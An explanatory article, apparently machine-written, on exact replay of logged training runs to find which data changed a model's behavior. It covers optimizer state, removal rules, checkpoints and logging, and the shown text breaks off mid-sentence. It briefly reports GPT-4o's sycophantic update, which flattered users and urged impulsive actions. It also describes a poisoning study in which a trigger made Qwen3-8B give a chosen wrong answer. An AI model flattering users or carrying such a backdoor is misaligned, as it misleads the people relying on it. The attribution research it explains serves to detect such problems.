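# Exact replay of logged training runs to find which data changed a model

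## Training updates, checkpoints and the question of which data caused a behavior

Exact replay tests whether a piece of training data changed how a machine learning model behaves. An engineer starts from a copy of the model saved before it was trained on that data, reruns the recorded training without the data, and compares the new model with the original. Exact replay is part of training data attribution, a field that tries to measure or estimate how much particular training examples changed a model's behavior.

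Suppose a company runs an assistant for its customers and trains it further every week on a new set of conversations. After about forty updates, the assistant starts agreeing with customers who are plainly wrong. None of the weekly sets looks bad on inspection. The company wants to know which updates caused this because the answer determines the remedy. It can remove a single faulty set, but if the tendency built up over many weeks, it needs to change how it gathers data.

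In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and began to withdraw it three days later because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including a new training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a slower case. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 and kept growing over later versions. No failed test or jump in a training metric pointed to a specific change.

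### What happens in a training step

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behavior depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training changes the weights in small steps. At each step the program takes a group of examples, the batch, and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the text in those examples. It then computes the gradient, which is the direction in which a small change of the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate sets how far. For the simplest procedure, stochastic gradient descent, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, write the step as

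$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{ki}, \theta_k)$$

Here $\theta_k$ denotes the weights after $k$ steps, $\eta_k$ the learning rate, $B$ the number of examples in the batch, and $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z_{ki}, \theta_k)$ the gradient of the loss on the $i$-th example. The program computes that gradient at the current weights, which depend on every earlier batch. Removing one batch therefore changes the starting weights and the gradient of every later step, even though those steps use the same data.

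Most language models train with a more elaborate rule, commonly one named Adam. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of recent gradients and another, $v$, of their squares:

$$m_k = \beta_1 m_{k-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_k, \qquad v_k = \beta_2 v_{k-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_k^2$$

where $g_k$ is the batch's average gradient. The weight then moves in proportion to $m_k/\sqrt{v_k}$, after a small correction that depends on how many steps have passed. These averages, together with the step counter, make up the optimizer state. With the usual setting $\beta_1 = 0.9$, a gradient from ten steps ago still counts about a third as much as the newest one. Two copies of a model with identical weights but different optimizer states will therefore move differently on the same batch. A checkpoint, if training is to resume from it properly, must hold both the weights and the optimizer state at one step.

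Training also involves chance. The program shuffles the examples and often gives new weights random starting values. It uses a random number generator for both, and the generator's starting number, called the seed, determines its whole output.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) describe a typical set-up in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights, on 5,900 examples of harmful advice. A single pass in batches of sixteen took roughly 370 steps. The learning rate rose to 0.0001 over the first ten steps and then fell steadily to zero. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Operators usually use "an update" to mean a whole run like this, not one step. The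 suspect batch, the data whose effect an investigator wants to test, may therefore be the sixteen examples in one step or all the data in a week's update.

### Why resemblance and timing are weak evidence

Searching the training data for text that resembles a bad output can find matches, but it doesn't show that they caused the output. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a tool of the same name that they built for the open OLMo models. It finds word-for-word matches between an answer and 4.6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text in about four and a half seconds. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer. A model may have learned the same thing from other text. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Misra and Mahowald removed a rare English construction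 ("a beautiful five days") from a training corpus and found that the models still learned it from related constructions. A search of the full corpus would have found many matches, but the models didn't need them to learn the construction.

The data that caused a behavior may also look nothing like it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, write only sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers could acquire the trait, so searching the training data for owls would not find the cause. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning. That would limit where it occurs, but LoRA is common enough that an operator could not rule it out on that basis.

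Training examples that look alike still differ in how they affect a model. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a set of career advice in which every example was harmful, and it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth that an attribution method ranked as most influential lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Removing the examples rated most harmful by WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is, made no significant difference.

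The timing of a behavior is also weak evidence of which data caused it. If a behavior appears after an update, that shows at most that something in or around the update mattered, and the GPT-4o update contained several possible causes. The previous thirty-nine collections may also have built up the tendency, with the fortieth adding just enough to make it visible.

The evidence in OpenAI's goblin investigation was correlational. OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, and that the reward signal for this personality favored outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. Goblin mentions also grew at nearly the same relative pace in samples without the Nerdy prompt, which suggested that the habit had spread beyond that setting. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 also found many mentions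 of goblins. It is reasonable to infer from this evidence that the reward signal caused the habit. However, some of the fine-tuning text came from earlier models, so its goblin mentions could be an effect of the habit as well as a cause, and none of these findings comes from a comparison with a model trained without the suspect reward.

### Training without the data

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched training data for the sources of a model's behaviors, then trained models on altered data to test for cause. They studied Tülu 3, whose developers published its training data, and noticed that it tends to answer with computer code when a question uses formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" occurs about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. They describe findings of this kind as correlations, and they tested for cause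 on a different behavior. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 replies that he did not invent it. They suspected about 250 examples that correctly deny false claims of the same form, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. They trained models with varying numbers of these examples, and the models trained with fewer denied fewer true facts. Leaving out the larger dataset of some 11,000 prompts that taught the model to push back against users also lowered the rate of false denials, so the cause was not confined to the examples that resembled the behavior.

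If two training runs are identical except that one omits the suspect batch, any difference between the resulting models is due to that batch. The run without the batch is the counterfactual run, meaning the training that would have happened without that data.

For a single example, the standard form of the test is leave-one-out retraining. Write $D$ for the training set, $\theta(D)$ for the final weights after training on it, and $f$ for whatever output the investigator measures, for instance the loss on a test question or the share of flattering answers. The effect of removing example $z$ is

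$$\Delta(z) = f\big(\theta(D \setminus \{z\})\big) - f\big(\theta(D)\big)$$

If $f$ is a loss, a positive value means the example helped, since the model does worse without it. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) calls this the oldest and simplest measure of influence and traces it to "case deletion" in *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (Cook and Weisberg, 1982), where a case is one data point.

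The idea was already at work in Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*: delete a point, fit the line again, and measure how far the estimate moves. One of his examples relates total employment to six economic variables for the years 1947 to 1962. The year that fitted worst, by the usual measure of an outlier, was 1956, but its removal mattered little beside that of 1951, which shifted the estimate more than any other year. The strangest-looking point was not the one that had shaped the result. In linear regression, moreover, nobody has to do the refitting, because the change has an exact formula in quantities from the original fit:

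$$\hat\beta - \hat\beta_{(-i)} = \frac{(X^\top X)^{-1} x_i\, r_i}{1 - v_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$$

where $\hat\beta$ is the estimate from all the data, $\hat\beta_{(-i)}$ the estimate without point $i$, $X$ the table of inputs, $x_i$ the inputs of that point and $r_i$ its error under the full fit.

Neural networks have no such formula, so measuring the leave-one-out effect of each of $n$ examples requires training $n+1$ models. For the small bad-advice dataset, that would be 5,901 fine-tuning runs. Results also vary with the seed, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that a single pair of runs may therefore not be enough to distinguish a small effect from ordinary variation.

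An operator who suspects one update can apply the same formula with the whole update in place of $z$, which requires only one removal. This is also a better test than removing the update's examples one at a time. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that the effect of a group of related examples is generally larger than the sum of their separate effects, so testing them individually could wrongly rule them all out. A narrower variant removes an example only from the step at which one particular run used it.

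### Estimates, and how retraining grades them

Because retraining is expensive, much of the field works with estimates. The best known is the influence function, which approximates the effect of removing an example by asking what would happen if the example counted very slightly less. In the notation above,

$$\Delta(z) \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta)$$

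where $N$ is the number of training examples and $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. Roughly, the formula takes the push that $z$ exerts on the weights, corrects it for that curvature, and measures how far the resulting movement changes $f$. It needs only the finished model and no retraining. But the derivation assumes that training reached the one set of weights with the lowest possible loss, and neural networks seldom meet this condition. Bae and colleagues add a difficulty that bears directly on the operator with forty updates: the formula has no place for the time at which an example appeared. It treats the weights as optimal for all the data together, although a model that has gone through many stages of training may have partly forgotten the early ones.

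Only retraining can show whether such an estimate is right in a given case. Sindlinger and colleagues trained language models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical feature or fact, and checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the feature or fact.

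The usual overall grade is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. An evaluator draws $M$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_M$ of the training data, all of the same size, and trains a model on each. For each subset there is then a measured output and also a predicted one, namely the sum of the scores $\tau(z)$ that the attribution method gave to the examples in it. The LDS is the rank correlation $\rho$ between the two lists:

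$$\mathrm{LDS} = \rho\Big(\big\{f(\theta(S_j))\big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\textstyle\sum_{z \in S_j}\tau(z)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

A value of 1 means the method ranked the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was unrelated to the real one. Only the order counts, so a method that overestimated every effect tenfold could still score 1. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 models were enough in practice. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, retrained on each at least five times with different random choices, and averaged the outputs.

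### What exact replay holds fixed

That averaging suits the question of how models from a training recipe would tend to behave without these data. The operator of the assistant, however, is asking about one model with one training history. Bae and colleagues write the final weights as $\theta(S; \lambda, \xi)$, where $S$ is the data, $\lambda$ the settings such as the learning rate, and $\xi$ the random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the batches. Ordinary retraining removes data from $S$ but commonly draws a new $\xi$ as well. For example, the paired models of Sindlinger and colleagues began from the same weights but saw their data in independent orders, so some of the difference between them may come from the order.

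Exact replay holds $\xi$ fixed. It starts from the checkpoint just before the suspect batch, with the same weights and optimizer state, skips that batch, and trains on the remaining data in the recorded order with the recorded random draws. If the operator suspects the thirty-first of forty updates, the original and replayed models share the first thirty, and the replay runs only the last nine.

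## What it means to take a batch out of a past run

Taking a batch out of a past run can mean several things, because a training step does more than read examples. It also advances the learning-rate schedule, updates Adam's running averages and, in most set-ups, shrinks every weight slightly. Deleting the examples from the dataset does not settle whether any of this still happens. An engineer could run the step with the suspect examples' losses set to zero, run it with a smaller batch, move the later data up to fill the gap, put other data in the gap, or skip the update entirely. All of these are reasonable readings of "train without this data", and they generally produce different models.

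### A run with a single weight

Take a model with one weight $\theta$, which starts at 0, and let each batch be a single number $x$. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$, so the gradient is $\theta - x$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight a fraction $\eta$ of the way toward $x$:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k(\theta_k - x_k)$$

The batches are 4, 8 and 0, and the learning rates are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. The weight goes from 0 to 2, then to 5, and then moves a quarter of the way back toward 0, ending the run at 3.75.

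Suppose the 8 is the suspect batch. If the replay keeps its slot but gives it zero weight, $\theta$ stays at 2 during the second step and then moves a quarter of the way to 0, ending at 1.5. If the engineer deletes the 8 instead, the last batch moves into the second slot, where the learning rate is 0.5, and the run ends at 1. The suspect batch therefore raised the final $\theta$ by 2.25 under the first method and by 2.75 under the second.

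The extra 0.5 arises because the repacked run trains on the last batch at twice its original learning rate, not because of the number 8. Even "close up the list" is an incomplete instruction, because it leaves open whether to rebuild the learning rate schedule. An engineer who rebuilt it for a two-step run, so that it again finished at 0.25, would end at 1.5 after all. Substitution gives further answers that depend on the substitute.

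| Second step of the run | Weight after each step | Measured effect of the 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on 8, as in the original | 2, 5, 3.75 | |
| Slot kept, no weight | 2, 2, 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Last batch moved up | 2, 1 | 2.75 |
| Trains on 4 instead | 2, 3, 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Trains on 0 instead | 2, 1, 0.75 | 3 |

### Trajectory-specific leave-one-out

The narrow variant of leave-one-out keeps the slot and removes an example only from the step at which one run used it. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, introduced the idea as SGD-influence, with a first-order formula that estimates it without retraining. They wanted to find harmful training examples in neural networks without assuming, as the influence function does, that training has reached the lowest possible loss. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training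 Data Influence*, gave the single-step version its current name, trajectory-specific leave-one-out.

Write $\mathcal{B}_k$ for the set of examples in the batch at step $k$, $B$ for their number, and $T$ for the total number of steps. The original run has weights $\theta_k$. To remove example $z^*$ from step $s$, start a second run from $\theta_s$ and let

$$\theta'_{s+1} = \theta_s - \frac{\eta_s}{B}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_s,\, z \neq z^*}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta_s)$$

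$$\theta'_{k+1} = \theta'_k - \frac{\eta_k}{B}\sum_{z \in \mathcal{B}_k}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z, \theta'_k) \qquad \text{for } k = s+1, \dots, T-1$$

The trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect is then

$$\mathrm{TSLOO}^{(s)}(z^*) = f(\theta'_T) - f(\theta_T)$$

where $f$ is the measured output, which Wang and colleagues take to be the loss on a test example. In the one-weight run, with $f$ the weight itself, the value for the second batch is $1.5 - 3.75 = -2.25$.

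Removing an example from a batch does not change the divisor $B$. Hara and colleagues deliberately keep the original batch size, and Wang and colleagues get the same result by summing gradients without a divisor, so the other examples in the batch contribute as much to that update as before. The later gradients do change. In the one-weight run, the last batch lowers $\theta$ by 1.25 in the original but by only 0.5 in the replay, because the replayed weight is already nearer to 0. So although the second batch moved the weight by 3 when the model trained on it, removing it changes the final weight by only 2.25.

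When an example occurs more than once in a run, removing it can mean two things. Hara and colleagues' original definition drops it from every step in which it occurs, whereas Wang and colleagues remove it from one step. The two definitions are equivalent for a run with a single pass over the data. Wang and colleagues tested both on a small image classifier that made three passes, removing an example either from the last pass only or from all three, with the batch order unchanged. An influence function gives the same score in both cases. An operator whose weekly sets share some conversations faces the same choice, because removing the thirty-first set leaves any copies in the later sets in place unless the engineer removes those too.

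### The weight of the remaining examples

Unlike the one-weight run, real training uses batches of many examples and an optimizer that keeps state from earlier steps. The table lists the consequences of each removal rule, and the text after it explains how they arise.

| Rule | Weight of the remaining examples | Learning rates of later data | Adam's averages | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
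| Zero weight, slot kept | Same, if the loss is a sum or keeps its old divisor | As recorded | Take in the remaining gradient, or zero if nothing remains | Applies |
| Drop and shrink the batch | Higher, if the loss is an average | As recorded | Take in the rescaled gradient | Applies |
| Repack | Normal, but in different batches | From an earlier point in the schedule | Take in different batches, fewer times | Applies fewer times |
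| Substitute | Same, if the substitute is equally long | As recorded | Take in the substitute's gradient | Applies |
| Skip the update | None remain | As recorded, if the schedule still advances | Stay as they were | Does not apply |

Language-model training commonly averages the loss over the tokens in a batch. In PyTorch, a widely used training library, averaging is the default, and the divisor counts only the tokens that the engineer has not marked as ignored, according to the reference page *CrossEntropyLoss*. Marking an example as ignored therefore also increases the weight of the remaining tokens. In a batch of four examples with 100 tokens each, ignoring one example raises the weight of every other token from 1/400 to 1/300. If the suspect example held 700 of a batch's 1,000 tokens, the rest would count more than three times as much as before. The replayed model would then differ from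 the original partly because the suspect text is missing and partly because the other tokens had more weight, and comparing the models could not separate these effects. If the engineer marks the whole batch as ignored, the average becomes zero divided by zero, so the replay needs an explicit rule for that case.

A summed loss avoids the rescaling, but removing examples from a batch can still give a different result from keeping them at zero weight. Many networks use dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and removing an example can change which random draws the others receive. The GPU may also add numbers in a different order, which can change the rounding.

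Repacking moves later examples forward to fill the gap, which keeps every batch full and avoids the normalization problem. However, every example after the gap is then batched with different examples and used at an earlier point in the schedule. The run also has fewer updates. If the learning rate is set to fall to zero over a fixed number of steps, a repacked run ends before it reaches the lowest rates. The engineer can adjust the schedule to fit, but that changes the learning rate for nearly every example.

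### What Adam remembers

The usual version of Adam for language models, AdamW, adds weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero by a small proportion at each step. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, extend trajectory-specific leave-one-out to this optimizer. They write its step as

$$\theta_{k+1} = (1 - \eta_k\lambda)\,\theta_k - \eta_k\,\frac{\hat m_k}{\sqrt{\hat v_k} + \varepsilon}$$

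where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the decay, $\hat m_k$ and $\hat v_k$ are the running averages $m_k$ and $v_k$ after the correction for the number of steps, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Removing an example means subtracting its contribution $h$ from the batch gradient $g_s$ before the optimizer sees it. From the update rules for the averages, the immediate changes for each weight are

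$$m'_s - m_s = -(1-\beta_1)\,h, \qquad v'_s - v_s = -(1-\beta_2)\,(2 g_s h - h^2)$$

The change in $m$ is a simple subtraction, but the change in $v$ also depends on the rest of the batch and can have either sign. If $h$ pointed against the other examples' gradients, removing it makes $v$ larger and the following steps smaller. The direct change in $m$ also fades much faster. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it halves in about seven steps, while the direct change in $v$ takes almost seven hundred. During that time, the altered weights also produce altered gradients, which feed into both averages.

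An engineer therefore cannot remove an example from an AdamW run just by reversing its contribution to the weight update. That correction would be exact under plain gradient descent if made immediately after the step, but AdamW's running averages would still include the example's gradient. Gradient clipping, which scales a gradient down when its overall length exceeds a limit, also complicates removal. If the example made the gradient long enough to trigger clipping, removing it can stop the clipping and increase the contribution of the other examples in the batch, even with a summed loss.

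When a batch is empty, the program can either run the optimizer with a gradient of zero or skip the update. Running the optimizer still moves the weights, because $m$ holds the earlier gradients. At the usual settings, with a steady learning rate and late enough that the step-count correction no longer matters, this step is about nine tenths as long as the one before it. It also shrinks the averages, advances the step counter and applies the weight decay. Skipping the update leaves the weights, averages and step counter unchanged until the next non-empty batch.

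A detail of the code can determine whether the optimizer still takes a step for the removed batch. PyTorch's optimizers take a step when the gradient is an array of zeros but do nothing when no gradient exists. A replay that processes the suspect examples with zero weight normally produces zeros, so the optimizer takes the step. If the replay skips the batch without computing anything, there is normally no gradient and no step. Both replays remove the batch, but their results differ from that point on.

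### Three removal rules on Pythia 160M

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) compared removal rules on Pythia 160M, a small open language model with about 162 million weights. The work was meant for deleting data on request, but the replay is the same. Abdullah X trained the model further on 20,256 short Wikipedia passages, in 1,266 updates of sixteen passages each, on one GPU, and logged the order, seeds and learning rates. The optimizer was AdamW, with a summed loss.

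The target was slot-keeping removal, in which the replay replaces each deleted passage with a zero-weight dummy and leaves the batch shapes, seeds and learning rates unchanged. If an update has no passages left, the replay skips the optimizer step but keeps its place in the schedule. Abdullah X treats this rule as part of the definition, and notes that running AdamW on the empty update would define a different target.

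There were four deletion patterns: 20 passages from early in the run, 203 from the middle, 203 from late in the run, and 1,013 at random. For each pattern, three replays started from the same checkpoint. One kept the deleted passages' slots, one filtered the passages out and left smaller batches, and one repacked the remaining passages into full batches. Repacking after the random deletions shortens the run by about 63 updates. Each result was compared with a separate run of the slot-keeping program. The figures below are L2 distances, the square root of the summed squared differences over all weights.

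| Deleted passages | Share of the run replayed | Slots kept | Filtered | Repacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, early | 100% | Identical | 3.1943 | 3.2366 |
| 203, middle | 80.3% | Identical | 1.7244 | 2.6036 |
| 203, late | 40.8% | Identical | 0.3264 | 1.9461 |
| 1,013, random | 100% | Identical | 3.2358 | 3.1935 |

"Identical" here means that every bit of the weights and the optimizer state is the same. The comparison run used largely the same code as the replay, so the match shows that the replay applied its rule reliably but is no evidence that the rule is the right one.

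The distances show only that filtering and repacking produced different models from slot-keeping. Abdullah X declines to use them as scores, and the results support that choice. Deleting 20 early passages gives about the same distances as deleting 1,013 random ones, so the distance does not track how much data was removed. It looks more closely related to how many steps the two programs had to drift apart. With a summed loss, filtering and zero weighting are also nearly the same mathematically, and much of the gap in the filtered column may be rounding differences that later steps amplified. A distance of 3.2 amounts to a typical difference of about 0.00025 per weight, which is not enough information to tell whether the models would answer even one question differently.

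*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the choice of target can change an investigator's conclusions. The paper defines influence by three choices: the behavior to measure, the change to the training data, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. Li and colleagues varied one choice at a time on a simple classifier of clothing images, for which they could compute the effects very accurately. Removing an example and giving it more weight produced different rankings of which examples mattered. Changing the training process also changed the rankings. Rankings based on one further training step had almost no correlation with those based on a fully re-optimized model, although five steps gave nearly the same order as one. They did not compare slot-keeping with repacking, so it remains unknown how often that choice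 would change a verdict about a language model.

### Matching the rule to the question

The operator of the flattering assistant wants to know whether one update changed the model now in service. Removing the data but leaving their slots empty suits this best, because the later data keep their learning rates and stay in the same batches. The loss should be a sum over examples, or a mean that keeps its original divisor, so that removing some examples from a batch doesn't give the others more weight.

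Repacked retraining, preferably with several seeds, is the natural reference for a company that has to know what a model would be like if it had never collected the data. Without that data, the company would have run a different program, packing the remaining data normally and setting a schedule to match rather than leaving holes in its batches. Abdullah X similarly assigns repacking to approximating an independently trained model and slot-keeping to reproducing and auditing one particular training history.

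Filtering is appropriate when it copies what the company's own software would have done. If a stricter safety filter would have dropped the examples at loading time and left the batches short, the measurement should include the rescaling of the other examples in those batches, because the filter would have caused that too. Substitution is appropriate for choosing between two datasets, such as this week's customer conversations and another sample from an older collection. The result is always a difference between the two, and a single unusual substitute could mislead, so it would be wise to try more than one.

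For a whole weekly update, skipping is often the most realistic rule, since the alternative to a bad week's training was probably no training that week. The choice between skipping the steps and running them empty hardly matters if every weekly run starts with fresh averages and its own schedule, because with $m$ at zero, empty steps only apply weight decay. But if the averages carry over from week to week, an update of 370 empty steps at $\beta_2 = 0.999$ would wipe out the old momentum and leave $\sqrt{v}$ about 17% smaller for the following week.

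Operators should choose the output they measure as carefully as the removal rule. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the open model Qwen3-8B on science questions that included poisoned examples, which taught it to give a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared in a certain context. They then ranked the training examples with TracIn, a method that compares the gradients of training and test examples at several checkpoints. The ranking identified the poisoned examples with an average precision of 0.872, where 1 is perfect, when they measured the behavior as the model's score for the wrong answer, but only 0.481 when they used the average loss over the whole response. Retraining without the top tenth of the better ranking cut the trigger's success rate from 80.9% to about 5%. An operator worried about flattery should likewise count flattering answers rather than rely on a general loss, which mostly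 reflects other things.

All of these rules use the logged data for the later steps. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) distinguishes this from letting later data change in response to the removal. For example, customers might well have had different conversations with a less flattering assistant.

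## What must be recorded, and how the replay runs

Once an engineer has chosen a removal rule, the replay takes five steps:

1. Search the log for the first training step that used any of the suspect batch.
2. Load the latest checkpoint saved before that step, including the optimizer state.
3. Run an identity replay, which repeats the logged steps with nothing removed, and confirm that it ends in the original model, bit for bit.
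4. Load the same checkpoint again and repeat the logged steps with the suspect batch removed.
5. Give the same test questions to the original and the replayed model and compare the behavior of interest.

In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X numbers checkpoints by the update that comes next, so checkpoint 250 holds the state just before update 250. Other programs number them by the update just finished. An engineer who confuses the two can choose a checkpoint that has already trained on the suspect batch. The identity replay may not reveal the mistake, because the program can resume correctly from the wrong checkpoint. The final comparison would then show too small an effect, or none.

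### Why the identity replay comes first

The final comparison is sound only if the two runs differ in nothing but the removed batch, and the identity replay tests this. If it ends in a different model, either the record lacks something or the computer is doing the arithmetic differently, and the engineer cannot tell how much of a later difference comes from the batch. The next task is to find where the two runs first part. Saved checkpoints narrow this down to an interval. A log with a hash of the training state after every step narrows it down to one step. (A hash is a short number computed from a file in such a way that practically any change to the file changes the number.)

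In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) started from a released checkpoint of the open model OLMo 2 1B, with its optimizer state, and rebuilt the order in which its developers had fed it the next 50 billion tokens. They then repeated that stage with about 7,800 documents inserted and compared the result with the developers' own model. The log-probability of inserted documents rose by 0.0221 nats per token more than that of similar held-out documents. But the held-out documents also rose, by 0.0243 on average. Either training on related documents or running on different machines could explain that rise, and they could not separate the two. Repeating the stage on their own machines with the original data would have shown how much the machines contributed, but they had to do without this check.

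An identity replay can pass even though the replay with the suspect batch removed is faulty. Suppose a program takes all its random numbers from one continuous stream. The identity replay draws the same numbers in the same order, so it passes. When the engineer skips the suspect batch, the program does not draw that batch's numbers, and every later batch gets numbers that originally belonged to an earlier one. The program can avoid this by restarting its generators at the start of each batch from that batch's recorded seed.

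### What the log must hold

A batch is often too large for a GPU's memory, so the program splits it into microbatches, adds up their gradients and updates the weights after the last microbatch. Because of this method, called gradient accumulation, a log for exact replay needs an entry for each microbatch.

| What to record | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Identifiers of the examples in each microbatch, in order | The engineer cannot locate the suspect batch or restore the order |
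| Version of the tokenized data, including how documents fill each sequence | An identifier may lead to different tokens |
| Seed for each microbatch | Dropout and other random choices change |
| Learning rate actually used | Updates change in size |
| Accumulation boundaries | Microbatches combine into different updates |
| Complete training state at each checkpoint | The first resumed update may already differ |
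| Code, settings and library versions | The same instruction may give a slightly different result |
| GPU model, number of GPUs and division of work among them | Sums may run in a different order and round differently |

Exact replay requires more than the order of the documents. Language models usually train on fixed-length sequences, which the program fills by joining documents end to end. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark that asks developers to train on data in a fixed order, notes that identical training requires the same joined sequences and the same number of them in each update. Because that is hard to arrange on different hardware, the benchmark only requires the sequences to stay in the same relative order. This is reasonable for comparing models, but it rules out exact replay.

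A log can store the order of the training data as a list or as a rule that regenerates it. The code for *SwaFlow* (2026), an open set of language models, computes the order from a seed and one fixed version of the corpus, and can list the documents used in any step. A rule takes less space than a list, but it works only as long as the code still produces the same order. The SwaFlow release therefore includes checks that the regenerated order matches the order used in training.

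A checkpoint needs more than the weights and Adam's averages. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the state of the random number generators, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the data. With these checkpoints and deterministic settings, its replay of 2,100 steps of LoRA fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion weights matched the original bit for bit at every step.

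### Randomness that logs usually miss

One seed is rarely enough, because a training program often uses several libraries with their own random number generators. In *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, Morin and Willetts (2020) had to set two seeds in TensorFlow, the training library, and one in NumPy, a numerical library. Seeds are necessary for exact replay but not sufficient. Morin and Willetts trained an image classifier fifty times with the same seeds and batches and still got different models, because the GPU did not always compute the same result.

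If the log holds only the seed from the start of the run, the checkpoint must also hold the random number generator's state. Otherwise, dropout will switch off different parts of the network when a replay begins in the middle of the run.

**Augmentation and data-loader workers.** Image models often train on randomly cropped or rotated copies of each picture, a practice called augmentation. Separate processes called workers usually prepare these copies, and each worker has its own random-number generator. If a replay uses eight workers instead of four, a picture may go to a different worker and be cropped differently. *CropCop* (2026), a paper on a plant-disease classifier, derives each random change from the seed, the number of the pass through the data and the picture's identifier, so the result doesn't depend on which worker prepares the picture.

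Long runs stop and resume, often because hardware fails. If the program reshuffles the data when it resumes, some examples may appear twice and others not at all, and the original seed no longer gives the true order. The checkpoint must include the exact position in the data, even in the middle of a pass. The log must record the order in which the program actually read the examples, since this can differ from the order it planned.

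Many programs train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. In one common format, very small gradients round to zero, so the program multiplies the loss by a large factor and later divides the gradients by it. With dynamic loss scaling, the program also adjusts this factor during the run. When a gradient becomes too large for the format, the program skips the update and lowers the factor. After a long stretch without such a gradient, it raises the factor again. A replay that starts with the default factor may skip updates that the original run made. The checkpoints in *CropCop* include the factor, and the log records ten skipped updates.

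Engineers often intervene manually when the loss suddenly jumps. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team training Google's PaLM 540B saw about twenty such spikes. Each time, it went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the data that had triggered it. The team behind Meta's OPT lowered the learning rate before restarting. After a rollback, the log still contains the abandoned steps, which contributed nothing to the final model. A replay that follows the log from top to bottom will repeat those steps, so the log must record which checkpoint each stretch of training started from.

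Automatic interventions can also move data. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-weight model Ling, describes a program that skips an update when the loss spikes and inserts the skipped data at random into later batches. The planned data order would then list a suspect batch at a step that never used it.

The suspect batch may have caused some of the interventions in the original run. Without the batch there might have been no spike, and so no reason to skip anything. If an automatic rule triggered the intervention, the replay should apply that rule afresh to the new gradients. If a person decided to intervene, the replay cannot recompute that decision. The engineer can repeat the intervention or leave it out, and should report which, because the choice can change the result.

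**Calls to outside models.** Some programs use another model to score answers or write examples during training. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what someone would need to get the same reply again, including the exact model, prompt and library versions, the hardware, the cache contents and the other requests the server was handling at the time. Even matching all of these does not guarantee an identical reply, and a customer of a commercial service controls few of them. The log should therefore store the replies themselves. Stored replies are enough for an identity replay, but a model trained without the suspect batch may send the outside model text for which the log has no reply.

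### A complete system on one GPU

Abdullah X built a system that keeps nearly all of these records for fine-tuning on a single GPU. Before training, the program writes a plan that lists every microbatch in order. Each entry gives the example identifiers, the seed, the learning rate, the update number, and whether the microbatch is the last in that update. The program computes each seed from a base seed and the microbatch's position. At every microbatch it resets the random number generators of Python, NumPy, PyTorch and the GPU, which prevents the shifted random numbers described above.

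During training, the program writes the same information to a log in two parts. One part has a record of exactly 32 bytes for each microbatch:
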